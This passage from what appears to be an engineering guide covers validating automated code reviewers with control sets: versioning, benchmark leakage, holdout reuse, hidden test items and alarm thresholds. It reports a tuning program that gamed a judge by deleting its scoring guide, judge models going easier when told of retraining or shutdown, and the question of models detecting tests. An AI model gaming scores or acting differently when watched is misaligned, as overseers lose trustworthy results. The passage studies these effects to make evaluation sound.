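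| Evidence | Passed 400 generated inputs on 3 March 2026; two engineers read the code separately |
| Source and date | An engineer wrote it for this set on 1 March 2026; never public |
| Related items | Items 18 and 19 solve the same task |
| Disputes | 9 April: a reviewer claimed that the function reorders the list. It sorts a copy. Label unchanged |
| Use | Tuning set, 14 runs |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises keeping each person's original label alongside the final one, together with the version of the rules they applied. If the rules change later, the team can then see which definition produced the label. When the team divides the set, it can use the list of related items to keep all variants of a task in the same part. Jarmak does this because tuning a prompt on one variant in effect tunes it on the others too.

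### When to check an item again

| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The function must now return nothing for an empty list | Compare the item with the new text |
| Dependency | A library changes its default rounding | Rerun the tests in the new environment |
| Oracle | Someone corrects a test or a simulator | Rerun it on every item, good and defective |
| House standard | The project now requires type hints | Decide whether the standard is part of the requirement |
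| Dispute | A reviewer supplies a new counterexample | Send the item to adjudication |

A faulty oracle can distort the results for a whole group of items. Before Mahmud audited the simulation tests for the hardware benchmark, most models appeared to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs from one code-writing model. Much of this apparent miss rate came from the simulator quirks mentioned earlier.

A new house standard makes the reviewer's task ambiguous. A reviewer whose prompt includes the new standard is right to reject older work that breaks it. The team can update the control item or state in the specification that the older standard applies.

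### Correcting the set without rewriting old scores

Suppose version 1 of a control set has 60 items and the reviewer rejects four. An engineer then finds that one of the four is defective. The team marks that item as retired, notes the reason and date, and issues version 2 with 59 items. If the defect is clear, the item can move to the defective set.

The published result for version 1 remains 4 out of 60, or 6.7 percent. The team also recalculates the result for version 2 from the stored verdicts, which gives 3 out of 59, or 5.1 percent. If a new model also rejects 3 of the 59, it has done as well as the old one, but comparing its result with the published 6.7 percent would wrongly suggest an improvement.

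An edited artefact needs a new item number, because the earlier verdicts were on the old text. If the team replaces an item, it can compare new runs with old ones only on the 59 shared items, unless it can still run the old reviewer on the new item.

### Items that leak into training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of 20 public benchmarks four base models could recite. Base models are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its full question and reference answer and neither was in the input.

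| Base model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

ERNIE reproduced the typo "examble" from one HumanEval problem. HumanEval+ covers the same problems, but a recited solution counted only if it was that benchmark's own reference solution. The low HumanEval+ figures therefore don't show that the problems were unfamiliar.

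Models can also learn the hidden tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3 percent of its attempts, the agent model Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests, while its predecessor never did. In a replication with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an automatic judge found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and on 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

These experiments tested models that solve tasks, not reviewers. A reviewer might accept a reference solution because it has memorised it, and might also reject a valid variant for breaking a rule memorised from the hidden tests.

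Using recent items reduces the risk. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) examined benchmarks that appear in yearly editions. For six models, the median contamination score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for editions released after the model's training cutoff than for earlier ones. Jarmak turns this into a rule for each pair of item and model:

an item is eligible for a model only if its material first became public after that model's training cutoff

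The relevant date for an item is the date of its source material. If an engineer writes a new task today from a bug fix published in 2023, the date is 2023. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) uses the term "derivative contamination" for cases where the source leaked but the item itself did not. A search for copied text won't detect this kind of contamination.

The rule is becoming harder to apply. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of eligible public work. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the paper covers. Some developers also use newer data in later stages of training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's first stage used data up to September 2025, and its later stage used data up to May 2026. Private work avoids these problems, provided the model's supplier doesn't train on what the team submits.

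### Tuning until the known items pass

Suppose a reviewer rejects 6 of 60 good items. An engineer reads the six objections and adds a line to the prompt to prevent each one. The reviewer now accepts all 60, but it may still reject 10 percent of good new work, because the added lines address only those six cases.

The same thing can happen even if nobody reads the objections. If 20 prompts each reject 10 percent of good work and make errors independently, the best-scoring one has a 95 percent chance of rejecting three or fewer of the 60 items, a measured rate of 5 percent or less. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.

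*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the bias from repeatedly tuning on the same test data is hard to correct afterwards. A holdout set, which is data kept aside for testing, gives a valid estimate if the version being tested doesn't depend on it. A team that fixes 20 prompts in advance can adjust for having made 20 comparisons. If each result influences the next prompt, the prompts depend on the set, and the usual adjustment no longer works.

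One of their remedies is to reveal less about the holdout set with each test. Suppose a team tests three prompts on the set before writing a fourth, and any prompt chosen in advance has at most a 0.1 percent chance of a badly misleading result. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of results, each leading to one fourth prompt. The chance that the fourth prompt gets a badly misleading result is therefore at most 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 percent. If each test instead returns the exact number of rejections, from 0 to 60, there are 61³ = 226,981 possible sequences, and the same calculation gives no useful limit.

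Another remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which compares each version's result on the tuning data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, *n*, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than *n*². Thresholdout is of limited use for a small control set. In a set of 60, one item changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points, so enough noise to hide individual items would also hide many of the differences that matter to a team.

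Small tuning sets can also fail to show which prompt is better. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

Automated tuning can exploit faults in the testing software too. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote the instructions for a model rating code from 1 to 5. One version replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the model stopped giving ratings and the software entered a default of 3 for each. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program kept the broken version. Similarly, a broken reviewer could score 100 percent on a control set if the software treats unreadable output as acceptance.

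### Three parts with different uses

In practice, a team can divide its items into three parts:

- **Tuning set.** Engineers can run these items as often as they like and read every objection.
- **Reserve.** Someone outside the tuning work keeps these items and runs them only before a release. The engineers learn whether the reviewer passed, and nothing else.
- **New items.** The team verifies a few recent artefacts each month and adds them to the reserve.

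When engineers read held-out items to find out why the reviewer failed, they move those items to the tuning set and replace them with new ones. Wahi raises a warning when the tuning score improves but the held-out score doesn't. This is a useful sign of overfitting, but checking it after every edit and acting on the result would gradually tune the reviewer to the held-out set too.

Replacing items makes it harder to compare results over time. Jarmak recommends using results on recent items to measure current performance, and keeping a fixed set alongside them if a trend is needed. An improvement that appears only on the fixed set could be due to leakage or tuning.

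### Good items hidden in ordinary work

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this by adding 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Fifty showed cancers, and fifty came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and date of birth. The added cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case.

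Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where they knew it was a study.

| | Ordinary work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mammograms called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers was much too large for that. A laboratory test alone would have made the radiologists look far better at finding cancer than they were in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to cancers being rare in ordinary screening. The setting also changed, so the study can't isolate the effect of knowing about the test. Evans and colleagues suggest hospitals could use inserted cases for routine quality checks.

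*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that test airport screeners by adding stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real bags. Many countries require these systems. Some of the combined images look unrealistic, which could make the test less effective. Verified-good code inserted to test an automated reviewer can have the same problem if it is tidier or shorter than ordinary work.

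A model that judges each artefact in a separate request, with no memory of the others, can't detect that it has received several control items in a row. It could identify a test only from details in the request, such as a file named "control_17.py" or a missing discussion thread. The team should therefore submit control items with the same prompt, metadata and surrounding files as real work. The team also needs to prevent these items from being merged and keep the model's comments on them from taking up engineers' time.

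### Do model reviewers react to being tested?

The closest evidence concerns the consequences of a verdict. In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe, then repeated the task with one sentence added to the instructions. The sentence said one of three things: the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, shut down if it scored low, or released if it scored high.

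The judges mostly became more lenient. On 150 safe answers to one set of prompts, Qwen2.5 72B wrongly flagged 10.0 percent with the neutral instructions and 7.3 percent with each of the added sentences, a difference of four answers. The largest change was on subtly harmful answers, where the share flagged by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 33.1 percent to 23.3 percent when it was told about release. A keyword search of that model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

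Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that figure includes comparisons with no change. They also used older models and never told a judge that it was being tested. The experiment shows that a remark about consequences can change the false rejection rate, but not that reviewers recognise control items or treat them differently. To check for that, a team could give its reviewer the same good items both labelled as controls and hidden in ordinary work, and compare the verdicts.

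### Rerunning the set after every change

A new model version may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions scored the same research proposals, including a fixed set of 48 with 12 clean and 12 flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of a larger pool the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal. The same Mistral update didn't have this effect on code reviews, so a team has to test an update on its own kind of work.

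Testing only good items can mislead when the reviewing model is updated. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was more lenient towards the proposals human reviewers had rated highest and stricter towards the weakest. A control set would show only the leniency, which could look like carelessness. Testing defective items as well would show that Gemma 4 separates good work from bad more clearly.

A team can use this routine whenever the model, prompt or tools change:

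1. Before the change, run the old reviewer twice on the good and defective items. The verdicts that differ between the two runs show how much variation to expect from chance.
2. Run the new reviewer on the same items with the same rules for turning comments into verdicts.
3. List every item whose verdict changed, in either direction. Read the objections to items in the tuning set.
4. Compare the number of rejected good items, and the number of missed defects, with alarm levels that the team set beforehand.

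Small sets can miss part of a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5 percent of Zhang and Yang's 48 fixed proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 33 percent of the larger pool. Zhang and Yang suggest a wider check when a result is close to the alarm level.

When a reviewer runs on a hosting service, the model behind its name can change without the team's involvement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked its hosted models by regularly resubmitting a few fixed items with randomness turned off. Within hours, this revealed that the provider had restricted access to one of them. A team can do the same between full reruns.

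### The alarm level for 60 items

Suppose a team expects its reviewer to reject 5 percent of good work and has 60 unrelated good items. It expects three rejections, but the number will vary. If the true rate is 5 percent, the probability of seven or more is 1 minus the probability of six or fewer:

1 − Σ C(60, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 6, ≈ 0.030

Here C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 60. The table gives the probability of an alarm for several levels and true rates.

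| Alarm at | True rate 5% (false alarm) | True rate 10% | True rate 15% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more rejections | 7.9% | 56% | 90% | 99% |
| 7 or more | 3.0% | 39% | 82% | 97% |
| 8 or more | 1.0% | 25% | 70% | 93% |
| 9 or more | 0.3% | 14% | 56% | 87% |

**Seven rejections is a reasonable alarm level for a single run.** It keeps false alarms below 5 percent and will probably detect a reviewer whose rejection rate has tripled, but it will miss a doubled rate more often than not. Detecting a doubled rate more reliably without more false alarms requires a larger control set.

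With 12 reruns a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 12 × 3.0 = 36 percent. To keep it below 5 percent, the team would need to raise the level to nine. It could also keep the level at seven and treat an alarm as a reason to run the reserve, not as proof that the reviewer has become worse.

The list of changed verdicts can reveal a problem that the total number of rejections doesn't. If the old reviewer accepted all 60 items and the new one rejects six, the total is below the alarm level, but McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.031. A run with no rejections is also worth checking, since a reviewer with a true rejection rate of 5 percent would accept all 60 items only 4.6 percent of the time. Running the reviewer on the defective set will show whether it has stopped objecting to anything.

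Teams that check after every new result need a different method. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level after each new score, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats monitoring as a series of bets that are fair as long as nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false one to at most 5 percent.

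For the control set, suppose the reviewer originally rejected 3 of the 60 items, and each day the team resubmits one item chosen at random. It multiplies its imaginary money by 3 if the reviewer rejects the item and by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.895, if it accepts. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair:

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 1

If the rejection rate on the set rises to 15 percent, the money will reach $20 after about 50 items on average. Three rejections in a row at the start would trigger the alarm, because they would multiply the money by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
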